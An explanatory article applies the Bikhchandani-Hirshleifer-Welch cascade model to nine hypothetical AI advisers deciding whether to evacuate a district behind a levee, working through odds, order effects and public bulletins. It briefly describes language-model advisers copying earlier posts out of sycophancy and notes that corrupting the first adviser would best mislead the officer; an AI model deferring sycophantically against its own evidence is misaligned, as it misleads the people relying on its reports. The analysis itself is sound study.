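# Information cascades among AI advisers in emergency response: what the Bikhchandani-Hirshleifer-Welch model predicts and where it fails

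## What is an information cascade, and how could one arise among AI advisers?

An information cascade can arise when decision-makers act one after another and each sees what the earlier ones chose. Once those choices outweigh the next decision-maker's own evidence, everyone from then on copies. Copying can be reasonable for each of them, yet they can all repeat an early mistake. Economists developed the theory in 1992 to explain fashions, booms and other kinds of human conformity. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because AI systems increasingly work in groups where, as *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) points out, one model's judgment may become the next model's input.

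### Nine advisers and a levee

Suppose a river is rising against a levee and a city has to decide whether to evacuate the district the levee protects. Nine AI advisers work on the question. An AI adviser is a software system that recommends what to decide in an emergency, either to a person or to another system. The first runs the river forecast. The second analyses readings from pressure sensors inside the levee. The third triages emergency calls, some of which mention wet cellars, and the fourth watches traffic cameras, including one at an underpass that floods early. The other five work on rainfall radar, drone pictures, the load on the drainage pumps, the levee's inspection records and social media posts.

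They report in that order. Each adviser reads all the earlier posts in a shared log and then adds one word, "evacuate" or "hold". At the end, a duty officer opens the log and finds "evacuate" nine times. If every adviser posted what its own evidence pointed to, she has nine separate readings that agree, which is close to overwhelming evidence. But she may have only two separate readings if most of the advisers copied earlier posts.

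The log is a shared channel, meaning a record, feed or message through which advisers read one another's outputs. Designers of language-model teams already build shared channels. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of how these teams communicate, describes a "blackboard" design in which all agents post to and read from one central store. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) presents a system in which agents communicate only through the blackboard.

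Unlike a real blackboard, which holds plans, criticisms and reasons, the levee log holds only one word per adviser. That restriction comes from the original theory. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) concentrated on what they called the least informative case, where people see what their predecessors did but not what they knew. For real-life examples, they also looked for decisions made in sequence by people who combine their own information with what others did, and who face no penalty or reward for conforming. The levee example was built to meet all of these conditions.

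### Signals, odds and public belief

An adviser's private signal is the evidence that only it can see. Real evidence varies in strength, but in the simplest version of the theory the signal has only two possible values, "the levee will fail" and "the levee will stand". Its accuracy, p, is the probability that it is correct. At p = 0.5, the signal would be no better than a coin toss. This example uses p = 0.7, so each adviser's signal is wrong 30% of the time, whether the levee will in fact fail or stand.

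Before looking at its evidence an adviser gives the emergency some prior probability of being real; afterwards it has a posterior probability. Bayes' rule takes it from one to the other, and the rule is easiest to use with odds, where 3:1 in favour of something means a probability of 3/4:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A signal's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it if the levee will fail, divided by the probability of seeing it if the levee will stand. For an alarm with accuracy 0.7, the ratio is 0.7 to 0.3, or 7:3. Multiplying even odds of 1:1 by this ratio gives 7:3, so one alarm raises an adviser's estimate of the probability that the levee will fail from 0.5 to 0.7. An all-clear of the same accuracy would lower it from 0.5 to 0.3, and one alarm and one all-clear cancel out.

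(The even odds are a convenience. Few levees are as likely as not to fail tonight, and from any other starting point the posterior no longer equals the accuracy.)

An adviser with two alarms may multiply by 7/3 twice only if the signals are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true state is fixed, knowing one adviser's signal doesn't help predict another's. The advisers' signals will still tend to agree because they are all evidence about the same levee, but conditional independence rules out any agreement beyond that. For example, given that the levee will stand, a false alarm from the river forecast must not make a false alarm from the sensor analysis more likely.

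When the condition holds, two alarms give odds of 49:9, or a probability of about 0.84. But if both systems read the same gauge, the second alarm only repeats the first, and the probability should stay at 0.7. An adviser that arrives at 0.84 in that case is double counting, which means treating repeated evidence as if it were new.

The duty officer sees only the advisers' posts, not their signals. The public belief is the probability that an onlooker in her position would assign to the emergency being real. *Steering the Herd* (2025), a paper on steering such sequences of decisions with language models, uses the term in this sense. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), uses "social belief" for the same thing. The public belief starts at the prior and moves with every post that reveals something about the poster's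 own signal. A post that would have been the same whatever the signal reveals nothing, so the public belief doesn't change. A cascade is harmful because the advisers keep posting but the officer learns nothing more about the levee from the log.

### Four things that look alike in the log

In the 1992 paper's formal definition, a cascade occurs if "an individual's action does not depend on his private information signal". In the levee example, the drone pictures show a dry, intact levee, but five earlier "evacuate" posts outweigh them, so the drone adviser posts "evacuate", as it would have done whatever the pictures showed.

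A herd is a run of identical recommendations in the log, whatever its cause. Nine advisers might all post "evacuate" because the river is about to top the levee and each one's own evidence shows it. This is a herd but not a cascade, since any of them would have posted "hold" on different evidence.

Cascades and herds can each occur without the other. A cascade may last for only one adviser if a public bulletin from the river authority then leads the next to use its own evidence again. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues also describes herds in which every member would choose differently if its private evidence were strong enough, but no member ever receives evidence that strong. Someone who sees only the choices cannot tell such a herd from a cascade, which is why Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, had their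 experimental subjects state their beliefs as well as make their choices.

Advisers can also agree because they share training data, a base model or an input. For example, the river forecast, the pump analysis and the traffic adviser might all take the water level from one gauge. If driftwood jams the gauge, all three post "hold" while the water rises. These are correlated errors, which coincide more often than the advisers' separate error rates would produce by chance. The log doesn't cause them, because the advisers would have made the same three mistakes in blind answers, which are recommendations made before seeing any other adviser's output.

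Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction under other names in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide for organisations that run several AI agents. They call failure through a shared model "monoculture collapse" and trace it to how the system was specified. They use "conformity bias" for agents reinforcing each other's errors as they interact. They also observe that organisations normally build all their agents on the same base model, because making them different costs money and gives up the benefits of standardisation.

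The last of the four is simply passing on a false claim, which requires a log that includes written statements. Suppose the call-triage adviser mishears a caller and writes "water over the levee at Mill Road". The traffic adviser closes the road because of that report, and every later adviser repeats it as fact without weighing or checking it.

Reid and colleagues give an invented example from a factory. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", the purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000, the planning agent rearranges the whole factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. In another of their examples, set during a city-wide power cut, an agent misinterprets an accurate report. The agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning fragile but no longer failing. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean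 "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally, and the surge in demand causes a worse blackout.

Reid and colleagues call the factory case a cascading failure, which it is in the engineering sense, but it is not an information cascade. An information cascade can form without any false statement in the log, even when each adviser does the best it can with what it sees, so fact-checking the posts may turn up no errors.

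Other writers on AI define the term more broadly. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) counts a cascade whenever the earlier agents' positions predict the final decision better than the evidence in the case does. This test is practical because it needs only records of positions, evidence and final decisions. But it would also count a falsehood passed from one agent to the next, and it might count an error the agents share because they all relied on the same jammed gauge.

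The economists' definition is also ambiguous. The formal version requires only that the action no longer depend on the signal. The abstract of the 1992 paper adds that following the others must be *optimal*, and the 2021 survey includes that word in its definition. The two versions are equivalent for perfectly rational decision-makers, but they may not be for AI advisers. A language model might defer to two or three earlier posts merely because language models tend to be agreeable, a habit known as sycophancy, even when it should have stuck to its own signal after weighing the evidence correctly. Its recommendation would then no longer depend on its signal, so the formal definition would apply, even though the copying was a mistake from the start. Comparing the recommendation with the adviser's blind answer would show that it had changed, but a calculation like the one with the odds above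 would be needed to show whether the change was justified.

### A theory made for people

Three papers introduced the idea in 1992. One of them, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), illustrates it with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people arrive one by one. They all know that A is better with probability 51 percent and B with probability 49 percent, and each also has a private signal of equal quality. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person infers the first person's signal. It cancels her own, so she relies on the prior probabilities and chooses A too. She would have chosen A with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. The same holds for everyone after, and all one hundred eat at A, although their signals taken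 together make it practically certain that B is better.

Welch (1992), in *Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades*, applied the reasoning to investors who are offered shares in a newly listed company one after another and who ignore their own information to imitate earlier buyers. Parts of a 1989 draft by Welch went into his joint paper with Bikhchandani and Hirshleifer. Banerjee reached the idea independently and used the term "herd behavior" for essentially what the others called a cascade. The literature has mixed the two terms ever since.

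Bikhchandani and colleagues listed four existing explanations for conformity in 1992: punishment of deviants, practical benefits from doing what others do, a taste for conforming, and communication. The first three can keep a group on a bad choice, but their hold strengthens as the group grows. Communication, if it is honest and free, should lead people to the right choice. Cascade theory explains how a crowd can often be wrong and also quick to change its mind, which none of the four does, and it doesn't assume that anyone cares about fitting in. The theory applies well beyond restaurants. In an example from the 2021 survey that is close to emergency medicine, patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did.

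None of the 1992 papers concerns machines. This section applies their theory to AI advisers, and the levee example is hypothetical. The closest examples are prototypes and simulations. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) includes an emergency-response scenario with five AI agents. Its designers ran the scenario 50 times to show that their control software worked, and a script automatically approved every step that should have gone to a human. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026) is closer in structure to the levee example. Its language-model agents choose a response to a disaster, and each has private information that, according to the prompt, "may not be trustworthy". In one of the arrangements it compares, each agent reads the preceding agents' answers before giving its own, and in another each answers alone.

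Two of the theory's assumptions are especially doubtful for software. The first is that private signals are conditionally independent, which may not hold for advisers that share a base model or rely on the same gauge. The second is that everyone applies Bayes' rule correctly to what the others did. In Banerjee's example, the second diner works out what the first one's choice reveals, and the third works out that the second one's choice reveals nothing. An AI adviser that cannot make the third diner's inference will treat a long run of copied posts as strong evidence.

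## How does the Bikhchandani-Hirshleifer-Welch model work?

The simplest version of the model that Bikhchandani and colleagues published in 1992 rests on six assumptions. Applied to the levee, they are:

1. The advisers post one at a time, in a fixed order that all of them know.
2. Each adviser chooses between two actions, "evacuate" and "hold".
3. Each adviser sees every earlier recommendation but none of the signals behind them.
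4. Each adviser has one private signal. All the signals are equally accurate, and they are conditionally independent.
5. All the advisers face the same payoffs. In the paper, adopting a new behaviour costs 1/2 and brings a gain of either 1 or 0, so it is worth doing when the gain is more likely than not. For the levee, this amounts to treating a needless evacuation and a missed one as equally bad.
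6. Every adviser applies Bayes' rule correctly, knows that the others do, knows that they know it, and so on.

Before any evidence comes in, the levee is also as likely to fail as to stand. Each adviser therefore recommends whatever suits the more probable state, and tosses a coin if the two are equally probable.

### The first three advisers

Adviser 1, the river forecast, has only its own signal. It posts "evacuate" after an alarm and "hold" after an all-clear, so its post reveals its signal completely. If it posts "evacuate", the public belief rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

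Adviser 2, the sensor analysis, can infer that alarm. If it also has an alarm, the two alarms put the probability of failure at about 0.84, and it posts "evacuate". If it has an all-clear, the two signals cancel and it tosses the coin.

A "hold" from adviser 2 can therefore only mean an all-clear. The public belief drops back to 0.5, and adviser 3 is in the position adviser 1 was in. A second "evacuate" is harder to interpret, because it could come from an alarm or from an all-clear followed by a coin toss. If the levee will fail, adviser 2 posts "evacuate" with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85. If the levee will stand, the probability is 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65. The second post thus has a likelihood ratio of 0.85 to 0.65, or 17:13, which is much weaker than the 7:3 of a known alarm. Multiplying the two gives the public odds after two "evacuate" posts:

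7/3 × 17/13 = 119/39, a probability of about 0.753

Suppose that adviser 3, the call triage, has an all-clear. That multiplies the odds of failure by 3/7, to 17:13, a probability of about 0.57. The levee is still more likely to fail than not, so adviser 3 posts "evacuate" against its own evidence. With an alarm, it would have put the probability at 0.88 and also posted "evacuate". Its recommendation no longer depends on its signal, so a cascade has begun.

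The result doesn't depend on the choice of 0.7. Lecture notes on the 1992 paper, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, show that for any accuracy p, adviser 3's probability after two "evacuate" posts and an all-clear is (p + 1)/3, which is above one half whenever p is.

Adviser 4, which watches the traffic cameras, knows that adviser 3 would have posted "evacuate" with either signal, so it learns nothing from that post. It therefore starts from the same public belief as adviser 3 did. Its signal is also equally accurate, so it posts "evacuate" whatever the cameras show. The remaining five advisers do the same. If the first two advisers had posted "hold", all the later ones would have posted "hold" too.

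| Log so far | Public belief | Next adviser's estimate after an alarm | Next adviser's estimate after an all-clear | What it posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | What its signal points to |
| Evacuate | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.50 | "Evacuate" after an alarm, a coin toss after an all-clear |
| Evacuate, hold | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | What its signal points to |
| Evacuate, evacuate | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.57 | "Evacuate" either way |
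| Evacuate, eight times | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.57 | "Evacuate" either way |

The lecture notes compare this to deuce in tennis. One recommendation has to get two ahead of the other, and if each side wins a point, the score is level again.

### How soon a cascade starts and how often it is right

The advisers avoid a cascade in the first two posts only if those posts differ. For that to happen, the two signals must differ, which has probability 2p(1 − p), and adviser 2's coin must then land on the side of its own signal, which has probability 1/2. The product is p(1 − p), or p − p². After a split pair everything starts again from even odds, so each further pair multiplies the probability by the same factor. For an even number of advisers n:

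probability of no cascade after n advisers = (p − p²)^(n/2)

With p = 0.7, the probability that no cascade has started is 0.21 after two advisers, 0.044 after four and about 0.002 after eight. In roughly four cases out of five, a cascade starts after the first two advisers, and the other seven of the nine add no information to the log. Less accurate signals delay the cascade only slightly. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that even when signals are barely better than coin tosses, the probability of no cascade after ten people is below 0.1 percent.

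To find how often the cascade is correct, suppose the levee will fail. The first two advisers both post "evacuate" with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 and both post "hold" with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. The remaining 0.21 is the split pair, after which the same three possibilities arise again. A split only postpones the outcome, so the probability of eventually landing in the correct cascade is the share of 0.595 in the two decisive outcomes:

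0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195) ≈ 0.753

In general:

probability of ending in the correct cascade = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

By symmetry, the advisers end up in the wrong cascade about 25% of the time, whether the levee will fail or stand.

One adviser working alone would be right 70% of the time, so eight more advisers and a shared log add five percentage points. Adviser 2 is also right 70% of the time and gains nothing from reading the log, because the first post changes its choice only when the two signals conflict, and then either choice is equally good. Adviser 3 is right about 74% of the time, and everyone after that is within about one point of the ceiling of about 75%. Whatever the value of p, a cascade is at most six percentage points more accurate than a single adviser.

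The duty officer could instead collect nine blind answers and go with the majority. Five or more of the nine must then be right:

sum over k = 5 to 9 of C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9 − k) ≈ 0.901

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k advisers are right. So with the same nine signals, the officer decides wrongly about 10% of the time if she counts blind answers, and about 25% of the time if the advisers read one another's posts first. She can't lower the 25% by counting the posts in the log, because in this model the majority of the nine posts always matches the last one.

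Unlike the line of readers, the blind vote also keeps improving as advisers are added. This follows from a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, if voters are independently right with the same probability above one half, the probability that a majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. The theorem depends on independence even more than the cascade model does, and blind answers alone don't guarantee independence, as the jammed gauge shows.

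The figure of 0.753 depends on breaking ties with a coin toss. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues instead have an adviser whose evidence is balanced follow its own signal. Two matching posts then always reveal two matching signals, and the probability of a correct cascade becomes p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), or about 0.84 for p = 0.7. Cascades also start later, with a 42% chance of none after two advisers. The higher probability closes much of the gap to the blind vote of nine, so an argument about real systems shouldn't rely much on the exact size of the loss. The ceiling on accuracy is a more reliable finding, since under either rule the thousandth adviser in line is no more likely to be right than one who arrives just after the cascade has started.

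### Why the advisers lose information they have

Every adviser in the model acts rationally. When adviser 3 overrides its all-clear, its recommendation has a 57% chance of being right, compared with 43% for "hold". But recommending "hold" would have revealed the all-clear to the other six advisers. Adviser 3 ignores that benefit because it is trying only to be right itself. The 2021 survey calls this an information externality, by analogy with pollution and other harms that fall on people other than those who cause them.

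Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, call learning in an endless line of people efficient if the expected total number of wrong choices is finite. If everyone could see all the earlier signals, learning would be efficient even with noisy two-valued signals like those of the levee advisers. When people see only earlier actions, learning from these signals is inefficient, because with probability 0.247 (for p = 0.7) everyone from some point on chooses wrongly, which makes the expected total infinite.

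Brandl and colleagues also show that, for a class of signals that can be arbitrarily strong, a planner who could dictate how each person responds to evidence could make learning efficient. A planner who must respect each person's wish to be right and has a finite budget for rewards cannot restore efficiency where it is missing. The dictating planner is a thought experiment for human crowds, but someone who configures a group of AI advisers is much closer to that position because they can instruct each adviser to post what its own signal points to. Whether a language model would follow that instruction when it can see the earlier posts needs to be tested.

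### Why a cascade almost always starts

Two states and two signal values make the arithmetic easy, but the conclusion holds more generally. In the full 1992 model, the value of adopting and the signal can each take any finite number of levels. Every signal value must be possible in every state, so no signal is conclusive. The conclusion also requires two other conditions.

The monotone likelihood ratio property requires higher signals to point consistently to higher values. If P(q | l) is the probability of signal value q when the true value is at level l, the condition is

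P(q | l) / P(q + 1 | l) ≥ P(q | l + 1) / P(q + 1 | l + 1)

for every pair of neighbouring signals and every pair of neighbouring levels, with strict inequality for at least one signal. In words, as the true level rises, the higher of two signals becomes relatively more common. With only two states this is easy to satisfy, since one can sort the signals by how strongly they favour failure. With three states it can fail. Suppose the levee might stand, leak or collapse. Silence on social media could be common when nothing has happened and also when a collapse has knocked out the phone network, but rare during a leak. No ordering of the signals would then work.

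The other condition is that there are no long-run ties, meaning that no possible value of adopting exactly equals its cost. If one did, advisers who had learned that it was the true value would still be indifferent between the two actions, and a single weak signal could keep tipping them either way.

Under these conditions, the probability that a cascade eventually starts approaches one as the number of individuals increases (Proposition 1 of the paper).

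The proof starts from the assumption that no cascade has started by the time some late adviser has to decide. Each earlier post must then have depended on its author's signal, so each is a noisy clue to the true state. Each post multiplies the odds of any rival state against the true one by a likelihood ratio. That ratio averages exactly 1 over the posts that the true state could produce, so its logarithm averages less than zero (by Jensen's inequality, because the logarithm curves downwards). By the strong law of large numbers, the sum of the logarithms becomes ever more negative, and the rival's odds shrink towards zero. This holds for every rival, so a late enough adviser is almost certain of the true state. Because there are no long-run ties, one action is clearly best in that state. The adviser's own signal can change the odds only by a limited factor, such as 7/3 in the levee example,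 which is no longer enough to change its choice, so a cascade has started.

Many cascades are wrong because they usually start well before advisers are almost certain of the truth. According to a footnote to the argument above, near-certainty sets only the latest point at which a cascade can start. A cascade usually starts as soon as the evidence in the log is strong enough to outweigh one more signal. On the levee, that takes as few as two posts, and the public belief at that point is only 0.753.

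The model's predictions depend heavily on the limit on signal strength. Wolitzky (2022), in *Observational Learning and Herd Behavior*, a lecture at MIT, changes the example so that some signals can occur in only one of the two states. Anyone who receives such a signal knows the truth and acts on it, which overturns any incorrect herd. A drone picture of water pouring through a breach would be such a signal. Wolitzky concludes that a few experts can protect a whole population, but only if they are very well informed and everyone recognises them as experts. If the other advisers mistook the dissent of the adviser with the drone picture for a software fault, they would keep following the herd.

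### Why length adds no evidence

In a cascade, adviser 3 and every later adviser will post "evacuate" whether the levee will fail or stand. Each of these posts therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds at 119:39. A run of a hundred matching posts is no stronger evidence than the first two, though people tend to find a longer run more convincing.

Suppose the duty officer doesn't know this and treats nine "evacuate" posts as independent. She would calculate odds of (7/3)⁹, about 2,050 to 1, and put the probability that the levee will fail at 99.95%. The correct probability is 75.3%, so such a log is wrong in about one case in four, rather than the one in 2,000 she would expect.

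A unanimous log is also no stronger evidence than one with an early disagreement. If the first two advisers split and the other seven all post "evacuate", the first two posts cancel out and the next two bring the public belief to 0.753. It stays there through the last five posts, so the final belief is the same as if all nine advisers had posted "evacuate".

Rational advisers would allow for all of this. Wolitzky notes that people in the model don't become more convinced as a herd persists, since they all understand that actions are uninformative once it has formed. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) explicitly assumes that agents take into account only the actions from before the cascade began. To do that, an adviser has to work out where in the log the cascade started, which requires knowing the order of the posts, the accuracy of the signals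 and how the other advisers reason.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also give a general limit on how much information a log can contain, which they call the Two-Signal Principle. When signals have a maximum strength, the public belief under suitable conditions reflects less evidence than two of the strongest possible signals pointing the same way. Once it reflects more than one, the next adviser follows it regardless of its own signal and adds no information. The nine levee posts together provide about as much evidence as 1.3 alarms. Because the public belief rests on so little evidence, a small piece of public news can break even a long-lasting cascade.

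### What the assumptions require of AI advisers

The economists chose their assumptions to isolate one mechanism in human behaviour. With AI advisers, whether each assumption holds depends on how the software is designed or how it behaves.

| Assumption | Question for AI advisers |
|---|---|
| Fixed order, known to all | Do the advisers post in turn or several at once, and can a later one tell which posts its predecessors had already read? |
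| Two possible actions | Must an adviser post a single word, or can it also give a probability or its reasons? |
| All earlier recommendations visible | Does each adviser read the whole log, or only the latest posts or a summary? A running count is enough for a cascade in the simple model, as Bikhchandani and colleagues note. |
| Signals of equal accuracy, independent given the true state | Do the advisers share a base model, training data or a gauge, and does anyone know how accurate each of them is? |
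| Equal payoffs | Do all the advisers weigh a missed flood against a needless evacuation in the same way, and did their training reward being right or being agreeable? |
| Correct Bayesian updating, known to all | Can an adviser recognise that a run of matching posts is mostly copying? The strong pull of early choices in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* gives reason for doubt. |

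## What does the model predict for emergency decisions?

In the levee example so far, failure has been as likely as not and both mistakes equally bad. Real emergencies are rare, missing one is usually far worse than evacuating needlessly, and the river may change while the advisers are still posting. The 1992 model and its successors can include all of these conditions. For now, we assume that the signals remain conditionally independent and that every adviser still updates correctly.

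### Rare emergencies and costly misses

Suppose that the levee fails in only 5% of the cases in which the city asks the question, and that a missed failure does nine times as much harm as a needless evacuation. If a needless evacuation does 1 unit of harm and the probability of failure is P, holding does 9P units of harm on average and evacuating does 1 − P. Evacuating therefore does less harm on average whenever P exceeds 10%.

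Adviser 1 starts from odds of 1:19, or 5%. With a signal accuracy of 0.7, an alarm raises the odds to 7:57, or 10.9%, which is just enough to justify "evacuate". An all-clear lowers the probability to 2.2%.

A single "hold" from adviser 1 starts a cascade. Adviser 2 infers that adviser 1 saw an all-clear, so an alarm of its own would only bring the probability back to 5%, still below the threshold. Adviser 2 therefore posts "hold" with either signal, and so does everyone after it. An "evacuate" cascade takes two posts, because an all-clear after the first one would bring adviser 2's estimate back to 5% and make it post "hold".

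| Log so far | Public belief | Next adviser's estimate after an alarm | Next adviser's estimate after an all-clear | What it posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5% | 10.9% | 2.2% | What its signal points to |
| Hold | 2.2% | 5% | 1.0% | "Hold" either way |
| Evacuate | 10.9% | 22% | 5% | What its signal points to |
| Evacuate, hold | 5% | 10.9% | 2.2% | What its signal points to |
| Evacuate, evacuate | 22% | 40% | 10.9% | "Evacuate" either way |

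An alarm followed by an all-clear puts the advisers back where they started, so in a long line:

probability of ending on "evacuate" = P(alarm)² / (1 − P(alarm) × P(all-clear))

If the levee will fail, the advisers warn of it with probability 0.49/0.79, or about 62%, so they miss 38% of real emergencies. If the levee will stand, they raise a false alarm with probability 0.09/0.79, or about 11%. With a 5% chance of failure, a loss of 9 for a miss and a loss of 1 for a false alarm, their expected loss per case is 0.05 × 0.38 × 9 + 0.95 × 0.11 × 1, or about 0.28.

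| Who decides | Real emergencies missed | False alarms in quiet cases | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (never evacuate) | 100% | 0% | 0.45 |
| One adviser alone | 30% | 30% | 0.42 |
| Nine advisers reading the log | 38% | 11% | 0.28 |
| Majority of nine blind answers | 10% | 10% | 0.14 |

With the log, the advisers do better on average than a single adviser, but they miss more emergencies, which is the error the city fears most. A city that tracked only total losses or false alarms would see a clear improvement, and would notice the rise in missed emergencies only if it counted them separately. Having the advisers answer without seeing one another's answers reduces both kinds of error and halves the expected loss again.

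The duty officer also needs to read a unanimous log differently here. After nine "evacuate" posts, she should evacuate, even though the levee has only a 22% chance of failing. Nine "hold" posts usually rest on one all-clear, because the first post alone starts a cascade in 68% of all cases.

The direction of the bias depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With the same prior and accuracy, a single "hold" starts a cascade if a miss is between about 8 and 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Between 19 and 44 times, a single "evacuate" does. Below 8 or above 44, even adviser 1 ignores its signal, because no single signal of accuracy 0.7 could change the decision.

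The same thing happens if the emergency is rarer. At a cost ratio of nine, every adviser posts "hold" from the start if the prior is below about 4.5%. Blind recommendations wouldn't help, because each adviser would still recommend "hold" on its own. The officer would need to know each adviser's signal. Even with a prior of 1%, six alarms out of nine signals would justify evacuating.

With two possible states and a long line of advisers, a low prior affects how often they go wrong and in which direction, but not whether they can go wrong. *Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026) shows that with three or more states, the prior can also determine whether they can go wrong. In one of its examples, one action is best in the first and third states and the other is best in the second. A levee could be like that, since staying indoors may be best if it stands, and also if it has already burst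 and the roads are under water. In Chen's example, a group that doesn't start in a cascade learns the right action from almost any prior, but a wrong herd is possible if the group considers the first and third states exactly equally likely. Conclusions from a two-state example may therefore not hold in an emergency with several distinct stages.

### The order of speaking

Suppose again that the odds are even and the costs are equal, and that the advisers differ in accuracy and all know who is more accurate. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992, under the heading "fashion leaders", that if the most accurate adviser decides first, everyone else copies. They also proved that if all the others are equally accurate, everyone from the third onwards is better off when the first is slightly less accurate than the rest than when it is slightly more accurate.

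If the first of nine advisers has an accuracy of 0.71 and the other eight have 0.70, the second adviser copies the first because the first's signal is slightly more accurate than its own. The other seven also copy, so the log reflects only the first adviser's signal, and all nine posts are right 71% of the time.

Now lower the first adviser's accuracy to 0.69. Adviser 2 trusts its own signal slightly more, so it always posts what that signal points to, and the log gains a second piece of evidence. If the two posts agree, which happens about 58% of the time, a cascade starts. If they disagree, the public belief leans slightly towards adviser 2, and adviser 3 still uses its own signal. One more post on adviser 2's side is then enough for a cascade, while the other side needs two in a row. Adding up the paths:

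0.69 × 0.70 + (0.31 × 0.70) × 0.886 + (0.69 × 0.30) × 0.620 ≈ 0.80

After the first two advisers disagree, the probability that the line ends up right is 0.886 if adviser 2 was right and 0.620 if adviser 2 was wrong. Making the first adviser two percentage points less accurate makes the advisers at the end of the line nine points more accurate. If every adviser has an accuracy of 0.70 and coin tosses break ties, the result is in between, at 0.75. A first adviser that everyone copies would need an accuracy above 0.80 to produce a better result than one with 0.69.

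Some courts have long avoided letting the senior judge speak first. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues mention the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, whose judges voted from most junior to most senior according to the Talmud, and similar rules in US Navy courts. The 1992 paper similarly suggests withholding the first doctor's opinion from the doctor who gives the second.

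Putting the strongest adviser last helps less than these customs suggest. After eight ordinary advisers, the public belief is almost always 0.753 in favour of one side. A ninth adviser with an accuracy of 0.71 would join the cascade whatever its own signal, and be right about 75% of the time. That is better than the 71% the whole line would achieve if this adviser spoke first, but another ordinary adviser in ninth place would do just as well.

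With an accuracy of 0.80, the last adviser overrides the log whenever its own assessment conflicts with it. Its recommendation is then right 80% of the time, the same as if it had spoken first and everyone had copied it. But the officer gains a better idea of how sure to be. The last recommendation is 92% likely to be right if it agrees with the cascade and 57% likely if it doesn't.

The same adviser does more good in the middle. If it speaks fifth and contradicts a cascade, the public belief moves to 57% in its favour, which is weak enough for adviser 6 to use its own signal again. The ninth post is right about 86% of the time when the strong adviser speaks fifth, compared with 80% when it speaks first or last. According to the 1992 paper, a well-informed latecomer can break a cascade and bring more information in. This only helps if other advisers have yet to speak.

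According to the 2021 survey, cascades tend to form quickly even when all the advisers speak in order from least to most accurate, unless each later adviser is more accurate than all the earlier ones combined.

Order also matters when all the advisers are equally good. If the first two signals are alarms and the other seven are all-clears, all nine advisers post "evacuate". If the seven all-clears come first, all nine post "hold" on the same evidence. Two cities with identical advisers and readings could make opposite decisions because one city's river forecast arrived earlier. The 1992 paper points out that it can be futile to look for deep causes when an early chance event decided the outcome. For the same reason, someone trying to mislead the officer by corrupting one adviser would do best to corrupt the first.

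### Public bulletins

Suppose the river authority issues a bulletin that all nine advisers can read before any of them posts. The bulletin then acts like the first adviser's recommendation. With an accuracy of 0.71, it outweighs each private signal, so all nine advisers repeat it and are right 71% of the time. Without it, the later advisers would have been right 75% of the time, so the additional evidence makes their recommendations less accurate.

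Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992 that a public release of information before the first decision can make some individuals worse off. In their example, the release is right only 51% of the time, and each private signal is low, middling or high. Without the release, the first individual rejects only after a low signal, so a rejection reveals that signal. An unfavourable release is just enough to make the first individual reject after a middling signal too, so a rejection could then follow a low or a middling signal. The second individual loses more from this than it gains from the release itself, and its expected gain falls by about a quarter, from 0.0425 to 0.0311.

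Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch concluded that health authorities might do more harm than good by rushing out sketchy findings, such as early reports about oat bran and fish oil. That advice needs care when applied to floods, because the first adviser is never worse off for having the bulletin, and an officer who must act within a minute may have nothing else to go on. A bulletin that is accurate enough also helps everyone. In the levee example, an early bulletin improves on the 75% once it is more than 75% accurate.

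Once a cascade has begun, the harmful effect disappears because the posts no longer carry information that a bulletin could suppress. The paper shows that everyone then welcomes public information, provided all the private signals are equally good. The bulletin that is 71% accurate leaves the advisers at 71% accuracy if it arrives before the first post, but raises their eventual accuracy to about 84% if it arrives just after a cascade has started and the line is long enough.

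A weak bulletin can break the cascade even late on, making the next adviser's post depend on that adviser's own signal again. In an "evacuate" cascade, an adviser whose own signal is all-clear still puts the odds of failure at 17:13. A public all-clear only has to outweigh those odds, so an accuracy of 17/30, or about 57%, is enough, however long the cascade has lasted.

With the 5% prior and the cost ratio of nine, "hold" cascades start more easily than "evacuate" cascades and are also harder to stop. A public all-clear that is only 53% accurate breaks an "evacuate" cascade, while a public alarm must be about 68% accurate to break a "hold" cascade.

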